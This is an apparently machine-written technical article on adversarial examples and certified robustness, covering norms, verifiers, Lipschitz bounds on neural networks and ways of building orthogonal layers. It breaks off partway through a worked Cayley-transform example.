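# Certified robustness and Lipschitz-constrained neural networks

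## What adversarial examples are and what a robustness certificate promises

Certified robustness is a field of machine learning concerned with proving that no small change to a given input can alter a given model's answer. It grew out of the discovery in the early 2010s that changes too faint for a person to notice could make an accurate neural network name the wrong object in an image. Researchers proposed defences, but stronger attacks defeated many of them. The US standards agency NIST (2025) lists one evaluation in which attacks bypassed ten methods for detecting such inputs and another in which attacks circumvented thirteen published defences. A certified defence comes with a proof that, for the inputs it covers, holds against every attack below a stated size, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Lipschitz-constrained networks are one family of certified defences, whose architecture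 limits how much a change in the input can change the output. The proof takes little more computation than running the network once.

A classifier here is a function that takes an input, such as the pixel values of an image, produces one score for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. An animal classifier might give a photograph 2.1 for "cat", 1.8 for "dog" and −0.5 for "horse", and so predict "cat". The margin is the difference between the two highest scores, in this case 0.3. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the model changes its prediction. If a change to the cat photograph lowers the cat score by 0.2 and raises the dog score by 0.2, the model predicts "dog".

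The idea is older than deep learning. NIST traces it to work from 1988 and to studies of linear spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two groups, Battista Biggio's and Christian Szegedy's, independently found an effective way to construct adversarial examples for neural networks using the gradient, which shows how strongly the output responds to each input value. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) reduced the attack to a single step. The attack computes the gradient of the training error with respect to the image, then moves every pixel value by the same small amount in whichever direction raises the error. A step equal to the smallest difference in brightness that an 8-bit image can record changed a large network's classification of a photograph.

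They also explained why such small changes are enough. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n input values, and the weights have average magnitude m. An attacker who raises each value by ε where its weight is positive and lowers it by ε where its weight is negative increases the score by ε × m × n. With 3,072 input values, an average weight magnitude of 0.01 and a shift of 0.03, the score rises by about 0.92. The small effects all add up in the same direction, so the total grows with the number of inputs.

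Much larger systems are still vulnerable to adversarial examples. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used slightly altered images to mislead GPT-5.4, Claude-4.6 and Gemini-3.1, commercial models that accept both images and text, and succeeded in about 77 to 82 per cent of attempts.

### Measuring the size of a change

A proof about "small" changes to an input needs a measure of size, and researchers mostly use two. The Euclidean norm is the straight-line length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each input value. The maximum norm is the largest change to any single value.

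Suppose an attacker changes the brightness of a two-pixel image from 0.50 and 0.20 to 0.53 and 0.16. The changes are 0.03 and −0.04, so their Euclidean norm is √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05 and their maximum norm is 0.04. On a graph with one axis per pixel, all changes of Euclidean size up to 0.04 fill a disc around the original image, and those of maximum size up to 0.04 fill a square that encloses the disc. This change lies near a corner of the square, outside the disc. An attacker limited to changes of size 0.04 may therefore make it under the maximum norm but not under the Euclidean norm.

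The threat model is the set of changes an attacker may make, usually all perturbations up to a given size ε (epsilon) in a given norm. Certified defences generally assume that the attacker knows the whole network, including its weights, so the guarantee does not depend on keeping the network secret.

Digital images commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Dividing by 255 puts the values on a scale from 0 to 1, where one step is 1/255, or about 0.004. This is why papers write epsilon as a fraction such as 8/255. Under the maximum norm, an attacker with an epsilon of 8/255 can change every value by up to eight steps.

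Under the Euclidean norm, epsilon limits the total change across the whole image. CIFAR-10 is a standard test collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 values. A Euclidean limit of 36/255 allows a change of 36 steps to one value, or about two thirds of a step to all of them at once. A maximum-norm limit of 8/255 allows changes with a Euclidean length of up to 1.74, about twelve times the Euclidean limit, so an epsilon needs to be reported with its norm.

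### Random noise and chosen perturbations

Testing a network with random noise is no substitute for a proof of robustness. In *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found that a prediction can survive a great deal of random noise in the input and still be changed by a much smaller adversarial change.

They split CIFAR-10 into two-class problems, such as aeroplanes against cats, and trained a network on each. A gradient-based attack succeeded on about 90 per cent of the test images. For each of those images they recorded the smallest successful perturbation, then tried 2,000 random ones. When the random perturbations were up to twice as long as the adversarial one, only 0.17 per cent of these vulnerable images were ever misclassified. At up to five times the length the share was 2.57 per cent, and it took ten times the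 length to reach 41 per cent. (All these figures are medians over the two-class problems.)

The reason is geometric. Let the decision boundary, the surface where the prediction changes, be flat and lie at distance d from an image with n input values. Draw noise evenly from a ball of radius r around the image, with r at least d. Sutton and colleagues prove that the chance of crossing the boundary is at most

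½ (1 − d²/r²)^(n/2).

In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed direction, so very little of the noise's length points towards the boundary. For 3,072 values and noise five times as long as the distance to the boundary, the bound on the failure rate is below 10⁻²⁷. The measured failure rates are far higher. Real boundaries are curved, and the attack may have missed the nearest crossing, so the theorem explains the pattern better than the exact figures. For linear classifiers, *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) had already shown that robustness to random noise is greater than robustness to adversarial perturbations by a factor proportional to the square root of the dimension.

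Training with random noise also does little to protect a network against adversarial examples. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues measured an error rate of 89.4 per cent when they used their one-step attack on an ordinarily trained network. The rate was 86.2 and 90.4 per cent for networks trained with two kinds of random noise, and 17.9 per cent for one trained on adversarial examples.

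### Robustness at a point, verifiers and certificates

A noise test cannot establish a statement about every point in a region. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on Lipschitz-constrained networks, defines a classifier f as ε-robust at an input x if f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within distance ε of x. The definition applies to one input at a time, so the same network can be robust at one photograph but not at another.

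A verifier is a program that takes a classifier, an input and a distance ε, and either proves that the classifier is ε-robust at that input or returns "unknown". Its task can be seen as finding, for each rival class, the smallest lead that the predicted class has over that rival anywhere within ε of the input. If the smallest lead is positive for every rival, no change within ε can alter the prediction.

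A verifier is trustworthy if it is sound, meaning that it never certifies a region in which the prediction can change. A complete verifier also produces a counterexample whenever the classifier is not robust, so it settles every case. An incomplete verifier may return "unknown" either because an adversarial example exists or because the method is too coarse to rule one out.

For networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero, complete verification is NP-complete, and in the worst case the running time of existing methods grows exponentially with the size of the network. Incomplete verifiers save time by computing a pessimistic bound on the smallest lead, but the bound can be too pessimistic to be useful. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) describes a two-variable system that shrinks any existing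 disturbance to about 85 per cent of its length at each step. A verifier that tracks separate lower and upper limits for each variable loses the relation between the variables. Its limits grow by a factor approaching 1.2 per step, so the computed bound goes to infinity even though the true error stays bounded.

Instead of checking one epsilon chosen in advance, a program can compute a certified radius for the input, a positive distance below which a perturbation provably cannot change the prediction. A complete verifier could find such a radius by binary search, but this would take many computationally intensive runs. If the network has a known Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs, the program can compute the radius from the margin with one division.

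### Three accuracy figures

Researchers evaluate a whole model on a test set. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the model classifies correctly. True robust accuracy at a given ε is the share at which the model is both correct and ε-robust. Computing true robust accuracy is usually infeasible for large networks, so papers report two substitutes. Certified robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. Empirical robust accuracy is the share that the model still classifies correctly after the attacks that the evaluators tried.

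A model's true robust accuracy at a given epsilon lies between its certified accuracy and its empirical accuracy under attack. Certified accuracy is a lower bound because a sound method certifies an image only if the model is robust there, and it may fail to certify some robust images. Empirical accuracy is an upper bound because no permitted attack can succeed on an image that the model classifies correctly and robustly, and weak attacks may also fail on images where the model isn't robust. A tighter certificate can raise the lower bound, and a stronger attack can reduce the upper bound, without any change to the model.

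*BRONet* is a Lipschitz-constrained image classifier whose results show how wide the interval can be. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports a clean accuracy of 81.1 per cent for one version on CIFAR-10 and compares certificates with results from AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, at three Euclidean budgets.

| Epsilon | Certified robust accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Gap in percentage points |
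|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 69.9% | 76.1% | 6.2 |
| 72/255 | 55.3% | 69.7% | 14.4 |
| 108/255 | 40.4% | 62.6% | 22.2 |

At the largest budget, the network misclassifies 18.9 per cent of the images before any attack, and AutoAttack makes it misclassify a further 18.5 per cent. Another 40.4 per cent are certified robust. The remaining 22.2 per cent are undecided because AutoAttack found no adversarial example for them, but they could not be certified either.

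### What a certificate leaves open

Brau and colleagues stress that robustness and certifiability are logically independent. A linear classifier, for example, can be certifiable without being robust. Its decision boundary is flat, so the distance from any input to the boundary has an exact formula. If the score is 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 3.5 and its sign gives the predicted class, the two-pixel image (0.50, 0.51) has a score of 0.04. Dividing by the length of the weight vector, √(3² + 4²) = 5, gives a distance of 0.008, or about two steps of brightness. This certificate is exact, but the classifier is fragile at this image because a change only slightly larger than 0.008 can flip the prediction.

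The opposite case is a large network that has resisted every attack tried on it, but is too big for a complete verifier and too irregular for an incomplete verifier's bounds to certify. It may well be robust, but nobody can prove it. There is some evidence that such networks exist. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified defences, reports that complete verifiers have confirmed high robustness in small networks trained to withstand attacks, while most incomplete verifiers cannot certify high robustness for networks trained that way. A low certified figure for such a network can therefore be due more to the verifier than to the network.

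A certificate also proves only that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a network labels a cat "dog" with a large margin, the certificate guarantees that the network will label every nearby image "dog" too. Certified robust accuracy excludes these cases by checking predictions against the test images' true labels. A deployed network has no true labels to check against, and its wrong predictions can still have a large certified radius.

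There are four common approaches to robustness. Adversarial training generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network their correct labels, which usually makes the network harder to attack but does not prove that it is robust. Verification tries to prove, for each input, that no permitted perturbation changes a trained network's prediction. Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier that takes a majority vote over many noisy copies of the input. The strength of the vote determines a certified radius, which holds with a chosen high probability, such as 99.9 per cent. Lipschitz-constrained networks limit how much each layer can stretch distances, so one forward pass gives both the prediction and a certified radius.

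## How a Lipschitz bound turns a margin into a certified radius

The Lipschitz constant takes its name from Rudolf Lipschitz, a German mathematician who published a version of the underlying inequality in 1864. Let F be the function that turns an input x into a vector of class scores. F is Lipschitz if there is a number L such that

‖F(x) − F(x′)‖ ≤ L ‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs x and x′. The smallest such L is the Lipschitz constant of F, and any larger number is a valid Lipschitz bound. If L is 3, a change of length 0.1 in the input can move the score vector by at most 0.3. The condition applies to the scores and not to the predicted class, which jumps from one label to another at the decision boundary.

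### The certificate and its proof

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* that the margin and a Lipschitz bound are enough to certify a radius. Suppose class t has the highest score at x, with margin M, and an attacker adds a perturbation δ. Let a be the resulting change in the score of t, and b the change in the score of some rival class.

1. The whole score vector moves by at most L‖δ‖. In the Euclidean norm this gives a² + b² ≤ L²‖δ‖².
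2. The lead of t over the rival was at least M before the attack. Afterwards it is at least M + a − b, which is no less than M − (|a| + |b|).
3. Under the limit in step 1, |a| + |b| is largest when the two changes are equal in size. Each is then L‖δ‖/√2, and their sum is √2 L‖δ‖.
4. The remaining lead is therefore at least M − √2 L‖δ‖, which is positive whenever ‖δ‖ is less than M/(L√2).

The argument holds for every rival, so no perturbation shorter than M/(L√2) can change the prediction. The factor √2 comes from step 3. The attacker can move the score vector only a fixed distance, and closes the gap most efficiently by lowering the top score and raising the rival's by equal amounts.

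In the maximum norm, every score can change by the full L‖δ‖ at the same time, where L is the Lipschitz constant with both inputs and scores measured in that norm. The top score can fall by L‖δ‖ while the rival's rises by the same amount, so the lead shrinks by up to 2L‖δ‖ and the certified radius is M/(2L). Abduweili and Liu (2024), in *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity*, give both radii as cases of one formula. For the p-norm, which is the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of the absolute changes, the formula divides M by 2^((p−1)/p) × L. This divisor equals L√2 at p = 2 and approaches 2L as p grows.

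If a network with L = 1 in the Euclidean norm gives an image top scores of 3.1 and 2.4, the margin is 0.7 and the certified radius is 0.7/√2, or about 0.495. The usual test radii for CIFAR-10 are 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 (about 0.141, 0.282 and 0.424), so this image counts as certified at all three if the prediction is correct. With L = 1, certification at these radii requires margins of about 0.20, 0.40 and 0.60 respectively.

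A simple example shows that neither divisor can be smaller in general. Let F take two values and return them unchanged as the scores of two classes. F has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in both norms. At the input (3.1, 2.4), the nearest point where the scores are equal is (2.75, 2.75). Both values change by 0.35, which is the maximum-norm radius 0.7/2, and the Euclidean distance is √(0.35² + 0.35²) ≈ 0.495. In both norms, the certificate gives the exact distance to the decision boundary.

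The two formulas need different constants, and a network with a Euclidean constant of 1 may have a much larger one in the maximum norm. Dividing a Euclidean radius by √n gives a safe maximum-norm radius, because a perturbation of n values is at most √n times as long in the Euclidean norm as in the maximum norm. A Euclidean radius of 0.495 on a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values therefore guarantees a maximum-norm radius of about 0.009, or just over 2/255, which is far below the 8/255 common in maximum-norm tests.

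Using the last layer's weights can improve the Euclidean certificate. Many classifiers end in a linear layer that computes each class's score from the same features, using one row of weights per class. For these classifiers, Tsuzuku and colleagues also bound the lead over each rival separately. If L′ is a Lipschitz bound for everything before the last layer, and w_t and w_i are the weight rows of class t and rival i, a perturbation δ can shrink the lead over i by at most L′‖w_t − w_i‖‖δ‖. With rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), ‖w_t − w_i‖ is 0.894. The general formula would instead use √2 times the spectral norm of the whole layer, which is 1.789, so bounding each rival separately doubles the certified radius. Similar rows help because a change in the features moves both scores by similar amounts.

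### Why a large margin is not enough

Multiplying all of a network's scores by 10 multiplies both its margin and its Lipschitz constant L by 10. The decision boundary and the certified radius don't change, so a margin indicates robustness only when it is divided by L.

Brau and colleagues illustrate this with one CIFAR-10 image and two classifiers. An ordinary ResNet-56, a 56-layer image classifier, has a margin of 10.2 at the image, but its prediction flips after a Euclidean change of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz classifier has a certified radius of about 0.24 at the same image, which corresponds to a margin of only 0.34 by the formula. Because the ResNet's prediction flips at about 0.07, the formula also implies that its Lipschitz constant is at least 10.2/(0.07 × √2), or about 103.

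On this one image, no perturbation shorter than 0.24 can change one model's prediction, while a perturbation of length 0.07 does change the ResNet's. Even a perfect estimate of the ResNet's Lipschitz constant could not certify this image beyond 0.07. To certify a large radius, a network needs training that moves the decision boundary away from the data, as well as a good Lipschitz bound.

### The product bound

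Almost every feed-forward network built from standard layers is Lipschitz, apart from those that use attention, but its constant is unknown after ordinary training. The simplest way to bound the constant is to multiply the constants of the layers. If one layer stretches distances by at most a factor of 3 and the next by at most a factor of 2, together they stretch distances by at most a factor of 6.

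For a linear layer Wx + b, the constant is the spectral norm of W. The bias b cancels when one output is subtracted from another, so it has no effect. ReLU and most other common activation functions never stretch a distance, so they contribute a factor of at most 1. For a network with weight matrices W₁ to W_K this gives the product bound:

L ≤ ‖W_K‖ × … × ‖W₂‖ × ‖W₁‖.

Szegedy and colleagues published this bound in their early work on adversarial examples. Tsuzuku and colleagues list the corresponding rules for other ways of combining functions. If two functions have constants L₁ and L₂, their sum has a constant of at most L₁ + L₂, and concatenating their outputs gives a constant of at most √(L₁² + L₂²). The sum rule applies to residual networks, in which each block adds its output to its own input. If the added part has a constant of 1, the bound for the block is 1 + 1 = 2, and the product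 bound for ten such blocks is 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

The usual way to compute a spectral norm is the power method, which starts from a random vector and repeatedly multiplies it by W and then by the transpose of W, rescaling each time. The vector turns towards the direction that W stretches most. A convolution, which slides a small filter across an image, corresponds to a matrix too large to write out conveniently. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, avoid writing it out by computing the product WᵀWx as the gradient of ½‖Wx‖², which deep-learning software finds automatically. The calculation is needed only once, after training, but stopping it early gives a value slightly too low, which can make a certificate wrong.

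The product bound is always valid but can be far too large. Suppose a network's first layer multiplies two values by 2 and 0.5, and its second multiplies them by 0.5 and 2. The layers cancel, so the network returns its input unchanged and its Lipschitz constant is 1. But each layer has a spectral norm of 2, so the product bound is 4. With a margin of 0.7, using the product bound instead of the true constant reduces the certified radius from 0.495 to 0.124, which is too small for even the smallest CIFAR-10 test. Ten such pairs in a row still return the input unchanged, but their product bound is more than a million.

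The product bound is exact only if each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most. Scaman and Virmaux analysed the case where these directions are random and each layer has one dominant direction. In that case, if the layers are wide, each activation between two linear layers reduces the true stretch by a factor of about π. A network with five linear layers has four such activations, so the product bound is about 100 times too large.

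They also measured the effect on small ReLU networks with two inputs and 20 units per layer. With so few inputs, a search over a fine grid comes close to the true Lipschitz constant. The table compares this estimate with the product bound and with SeqLip, their refinement of that bound, which considers neighbouring layers in pairs and accounts for how the activations between them limit the alignment.

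| Layers | Product bound | SeqLip | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 134.4 | 72.9 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 294.6 | 130.2 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

At ten layers, the product bound is about 1,100 times the value from the grid. For AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, the product bound is 3.62 × 10⁷, so a margin of 10 would certify a radius of only about 0.0000002. SeqLip lowers the AlexNet figure to 5.45 × 10⁶, but for large layers it relies on a search that may miss the worst case. As Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) point out in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, the result may then be below the true constant, so it can't support a certificate.

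Tsuzuku and colleagues measured where the slack arises in a small convolutional network for 28 × 28-pixel images. After ordinary training, the product-style bound was about 40 times their estimate of the true constant. Replacing the constant for the whole input space with one for the neighbourhood of each image increased the radius by only a further factor of 1.13. The smallest adversarial perturbation they found was still 1.82 times the radius from this local constant. Because they estimated the true constants from the largest gradients they could find, which may be too low, the factor of 40 may be somewhat overstated, but most of the slack still came from multiplying the layers' bounds.

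### Why the exact constant is hard to compute

A ReLU unit is on when its input is positive and off otherwise. As long as no unit switches, the network is linear, and the most it can stretch a change in its input is the spectral norm of a single matrix. The Lipschitz constant is the largest such norm over all the on-off patterns that some input can produce. Twenty units have about a million possible patterns, and 100 units have about 10³⁰.

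No known method avoids this growth in general. Scaman and Virmaux prove that computing the Euclidean constant is NP-hard even for a ReLU network with two linear layers, so an efficient algorithm for it would also solve many problems that have no known efficient algorithm. They prove this by choosing weights for which finding the worst pattern means maximising a convex quadratic function over a cube, which was already known to be NP-hard.

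Guaranteed approximation is hard too. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, show that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an estimate within a factor close to the number of input values. This holds for the maximum norm and the 1-norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) extends the hardness of exact computation for two-layer networks to every p-norm. It also reports that for three layers, approximation within any factor is NP-hard, because it requires telling a constant of zero from a positive one. If a ReLU follows the output of a two-layer network, the result is zero everywhere exactly when the original output is never positive, and checking that is NP-hard.

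These theorems concern the worst case over all possible weights. They rule out a fast method that is accurate for every network, but we can still choose or train a network whose constant is easy to bound.

### Tighter bounds for trained networks

The product bound uses only the fact that an activation function's outputs are never farther apart than its inputs, which allows slopes between any two points to be anywhere from −1 to 1. ReLU's output also never decreases when its input increases, so its slopes lie between 0 and 1.

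The function ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x), written as a two-layer network, has a product bound of √13 × √2, or about 5.1. If each ReLU's slope can be anything between 0 and 1, the overall slope is between −2 and 3, so the Lipschitz constant is at most 3. The true constant is 1, because both units switch on at the same point and the function equals ReLU(x). Using the range of slopes removes about half of the product bound's excess over the true constant here. The rest remains because this method ignores the fact that the units switch together.

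LipSDP, the method of Fazlyab and colleagues, applies this idea to a whole network. It writes the slope limits of each unit as a quadratic inequality, gives each inequality a non-negative weight, and searches for weights that make the inequalities together imply a Lipschitz bound. This search is a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem that constrains the eigenvalues of a matrix. Fazlyab and colleagues report that the bounds nearly equal the true constant on networks trained for MNIST. But the matrix covers all layers at once, so the computation required rises steeply with depth.

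*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) breaks the large problem into a sequence of small ones, each involving the weights of two neighbouring layers. Each stage computes a matrix that passes the necessary information to the next, and the total computation grows in proportion to the depth. The method also uses local bounds, which only have to hold within a chosen distance of one input.

A local bound can be much smaller because many units cannot switch near a given input. In *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* (2021), Huang, Zhang and colleagues compute limits on the input to every ReLU within the region, find the units that must stay off, and delete the matching rows and columns before computing the spectral norms. Deleting rows or columns never increases a spectral norm, so the result is at least as tight as the product bound. Suppose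 a ReLU layer separates the two matrices in the earlier example, and the second unit is off throughout the region. The remaining factors are 2 and 0.5, so the bound drops from 4 to 1.

Huang and colleagues trained networks with this bound and a modified ReLU that also becomes constant above a learned threshold. They could remove more than 45 per cent of the rows and columns, and reached a certified accuracy of 54.3 per cent on CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean radius of 36/255, or 60.7 per cent with a different activation function. But the method must recompute the spectral norms for every input.

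Xu and Sivaranjani narrow the slope limits of each unit instead of only deleting units. Starting at the first layer, they bound how far each unit's input can move, work out which slopes are possible over that range, and use those slopes in the next stage. A unit with the S-shaped tanh activation function has slopes close to zero if it stays on the flat part of the curve.

The gains vary widely. The most accurate version of the method gave a bound more than 10⁷ times smaller than LipSDP's on one randomly generated 40-layer network, and more than 10⁹ times smaller on a 60-layer one. To finish in time, LipSDP had to be run on groups of ten layers and the results multiplied, and its bounds covered the whole input space. In a random 30-layer network, the product bound was 3.07 × 10¹⁰, while the gradient norm at the chosen input was 0.0015. As the region shrank, the local bounds fell towards this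 gradient norm, which no valid bound can go below.

A trained classifier gives a better idea of the practical benefit. Xu and Sivaranjani trained a network with three hidden layers on MNIST, with a penalty on large gradients, and certified 20 test points. The mean certified radius was 6.14 times larger with local bounds than with the product bound, which was 236.4. This gain is useful but much smaller than the factors for random networks, which had only five input values and many more layers. A local bound holds only within some distance of the image, so the certified radius is the smaller of that distance and the radius the formula returns. For example, a bound that holds within 0.1 of an image cannot certify a radius of 0.2.

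### Training against the product bound

Because the product bound is loose, many researchers replaced it with semidefinite methods, both for measuring networks and for training them. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* that this is often unnecessary for training. A network can usually represent nearly the same function with many different sets of weights. If the training objective penalises the product bound, the optimiser can move towards weights for which the bound is tight.

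They identify four causes of looseness:

- **Dead units.** Let y = ReLU(1000x) and z = ReLU(−1000y). The product bound is a million, but z is always zero.
- **Biases.** The biases determine where each unit is steepest, and so whether the steep parts of several units add up or lie far apart. Neither the product bound nor global semidefinite bounds use the biases, so both have to assume the worst.
- **Rescaling.** Multiplying the weights going into a ReLU unit by 10 and dividing the weights coming out by 10 leaves the function unchanged, but can greatly increase the product of the norms.
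- **Uneven stretching.** A layer may stretch some directions much more than others, with a later layer undoing the difference.

The example of the two cancelling layers belongs to the last group. Kuang and colleagues prove that if several square matrices multiply to the identity, their product bound is 1 exactly when each matrix stretches all directions equally. Minimising the bound would replace both layers in the example with ones that preserve lengths, lowering the bound from 4 to 1 without changing the function.

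They tested rescaling alone on a three-layer ReLU network trained on MNIST. The product bound was 26.78. ECLipsE, an earlier semidefinite method by Xu and Sivaranjani, gave a tighter bound of 17.88 in 4 minutes and 46 seconds. Choosing the best scale for each unit reduced the product bound to 21.94 in 31 seconds. Rescaling therefore achieved more than half of the semidefinite method's improvement without changing the function.

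For training, they add μ times the product bound to the usual loss, raising μ when the bound is above its target and lowering it when the bound is below. They also replace ReLU with two outputs, the cosine and sine of each unit's input. Because sin² + cos² = 1, this pair preserves the length of very small changes and has no dead region. It can also replace the biases.

On MNIST, they compared this method with four architectures that guarantee a Lipschitz bound through their layer design, at ten targets for L between 10 and 100. The new method had the lowest training loss at the seven loosest targets. Convex Potential Layers, one of the four architectures, did better at the three tightest. At L = 10, ordinary ReLU networks with the same penalty had about ten times the loss of Convex Potential Layers, so the penalty alone does not explain the results. Test accuracy was between 98.05 and 98.79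 per cent for every method at every target. Because they compared training loss rather than certified accuracy, the results support the claim that the product bound is good enough to train with, but not that it produces better certificates.

A second experiment used autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it, with a limit of L = 1 in a learned norm. The method had the lowest reconstruction error at all five sizes of compressed code. Its training error was 12 to 24 per cent below that of principal component analysis, a standard linear method. The other Lipschitz-constrained networks did about as well as principal component analysis or worse.

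Tsuzuku and colleagues had already found evidence for the same mechanism. When they trained their small convolutional network for large margins relative to its Lipschitz bound, the ratio of the bound to the estimated true constant fell from about 40 to 1.42. The median certified radius rose from 0.012 to 1.02, which is larger than the median size of the adversarial perturbations they found for the ordinarily trained network, 0.97.

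Most Lipschitz-constrained classifiers keep the Lipschitz constant of every layer at or below 1. The product bound is then at most 1 at any depth, but it can still be loose. If one layer multiplies two values by 1 and 0.5 and the next multiplies them by 0.5 and 1, the product bound is 1 while the network halves every distance. The margin shrinks too, so the certified radius is half of what it could be. Orthogonal matrices avoid this loss because they preserve the length of every vector.

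## Building linear and convolutional layers that cannot amplify a perturbation

A square matrix W is orthogonal if WᵀW = I, where I is the identity matrix. All its singular values are then 1. Orthogonal layers avoid a loss of margin. They also help in training deep networks, because backpropagation multiplies the gradient by the transposes of the same matrices, which preserves the gradient's length.

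Many layers have different numbers of inputs and outputs, so their matrices are not square and cannot be orthogonal. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes the nearest equivalent, a semi-orthogonal matrix. If there are at least as many outputs as inputs, the columns can be perpendicular vectors of length 1, and the layer preserves the length of every vector. If there are fewer outputs, only the rows can be perpendicular vectors of length 1, and the layer never stretches a vector but maps some nonzero vectors to zero. For example, the single row (0.6, 0.8) maps the vector (0.6, 0.8) to 1, preserving its length, and maps (0.8, −0.6) to 0.

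An ordinary training step changes the weights in whatever direction reduces the error, so a matrix that starts orthogonal does not stay orthogonal. Brau and colleagues group the remedies by where they impose the constraint. A designer can add a penalty to the training loss, compute the weights from free parameters with a formula that always gives a matrix that satisfies the constraint, or use an optimizer that moves only among orthogonal matrices.

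### A penalty in the training loss

Parseval networks, which date from 2017, add this penalty for each weight matrix:

(β/2) ‖WᵀW − I‖²

The norm here is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero exactly when W is orthogonal.

Minimising the penalty alone would work well. With β and the learning rate both set to ½, one gradient step replaces W with W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)). This is also one step of the Björck–Bowie algorithm (1971), which finds the orthogonal matrix closest to a given one. Each step changes a singular value σ to σ(3 − σ²)/2, so a value of 0.5 becomes 0.688, then 0.869, 0.975 and 0.999. Three steps are often enough during training, and about 15 give a more exact result for the finished network, according to the technical appendix to *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (Prach, Brau and colleagues, 2024).

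Training also minimises the classification loss, so the weights settle where the gradients of the loss and the orthogonality penalty balance. Suppose the penalty coefficient β is 0.01 and the classification loss falls by 0.01 for each unit increase in a singular value σ. The two gradients then cancel at σ ≈ 1.19, and the product bound for ten such layers is almost 6 instead of 1. Exact orthogonality would require running the Björck–Bowie algorithm to convergence after every weight update, which takes too much computation. A penalty therefore keeps the weights close to orthogonal but does not guarantee exact orthogonality, so a certificate has to use a bound computed from the trained weights.

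### Formulas that produce constrained weights

The second approach is parameterization. The optimizer adjusts a free matrix θ, and the layer applies W = Φ(θ), where Φ gives a spectral norm of at most 1 for every θ. The constraint therefore holds throughout training, and ordinary gradient descent works. However, every training step has to compute Φ for every layer and differentiate through it. After training, a program can usually compute W once and store it.

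The simplest formula is spectral normalization, Φ(θ) = θ/‖θ‖, which divides a matrix by its largest singular value. The power method estimates this value. Because the weights change little between training steps, the program can reuse the vector from the previous step and improve it with a single iteration. For a c × c matrix, this takes time proportional to c², compared with about c³ for a full singular value decomposition. A final certificate needs more iterations or an upper bound on the largest singular value.

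Spectral normalization divides a layer's weights by their largest singular value, which sets only that value to 1. Singular values of 4, 2 and 0.4 become 1, 0.5 and 0.1, and a gradient that passes through several such layers can almost vanish. To avoid this, *LipSSD* (2026), a Lipschitz-constrained object detector, uses orthogonal layers.

Almost-orthogonal Lipschitz layers (AOL) rescale each column separately. Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, start from a free matrix P and compute PᵀP, whose entries are the inner products between the columns of P. They then set W = PD, where D is a diagonal matrix with entries

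Dᵢᵢ = (Σⱼ |PᵀP|ᵢⱼ)^(−1/2).

Let P have the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). PᵀP has the rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), which sum to 2 and 3, so the formula divides the first column of P by √2 and the second by √3. This rescaling lowers the singular values from 1.618 and 0.618 to 1 and 0.408.

In each row of the symmetric matrix D⁻² − PᵀP, the diagonal entry equals the sum of the absolute values of the other entries. A symmetric matrix with this property has no negative eigenvalues, so ‖Px‖ ≤ ‖D⁻¹x‖ for every x. Replacing x with Dx gives the bound ‖PDx‖ ≤ ‖x‖.

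If the columns of P are perpendicular, the formula scales each to length 1, so W preserves lengths exactly. It makes overlapping columns shorter than that, so training for large margins favours perpendicular columns. The method needs one matrix product and no iteration.

The Cayley transform produces exactly orthogonal matrices. It uses a skew-symmetric matrix, one for which Aᵀ = −A, and any free matrix θ gives one through A = θ − θᵀ. The transform is

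Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

For a skew-symmetric A, the vector Ax is perpendicular to x, so x + Ax and x − Ax have the same length. Q maps x + Ax to x − Ax, so it preserves lengths.

Take the A with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0):

1. I − A has the rows (1, −1) and (1, 1).
2. I + A has the rows (1, 1) and (−1, 1), and its inverse has the rows (½, −½) and (½, ½).
3. Their product Q has the rows (0, −1) and (1, 0).

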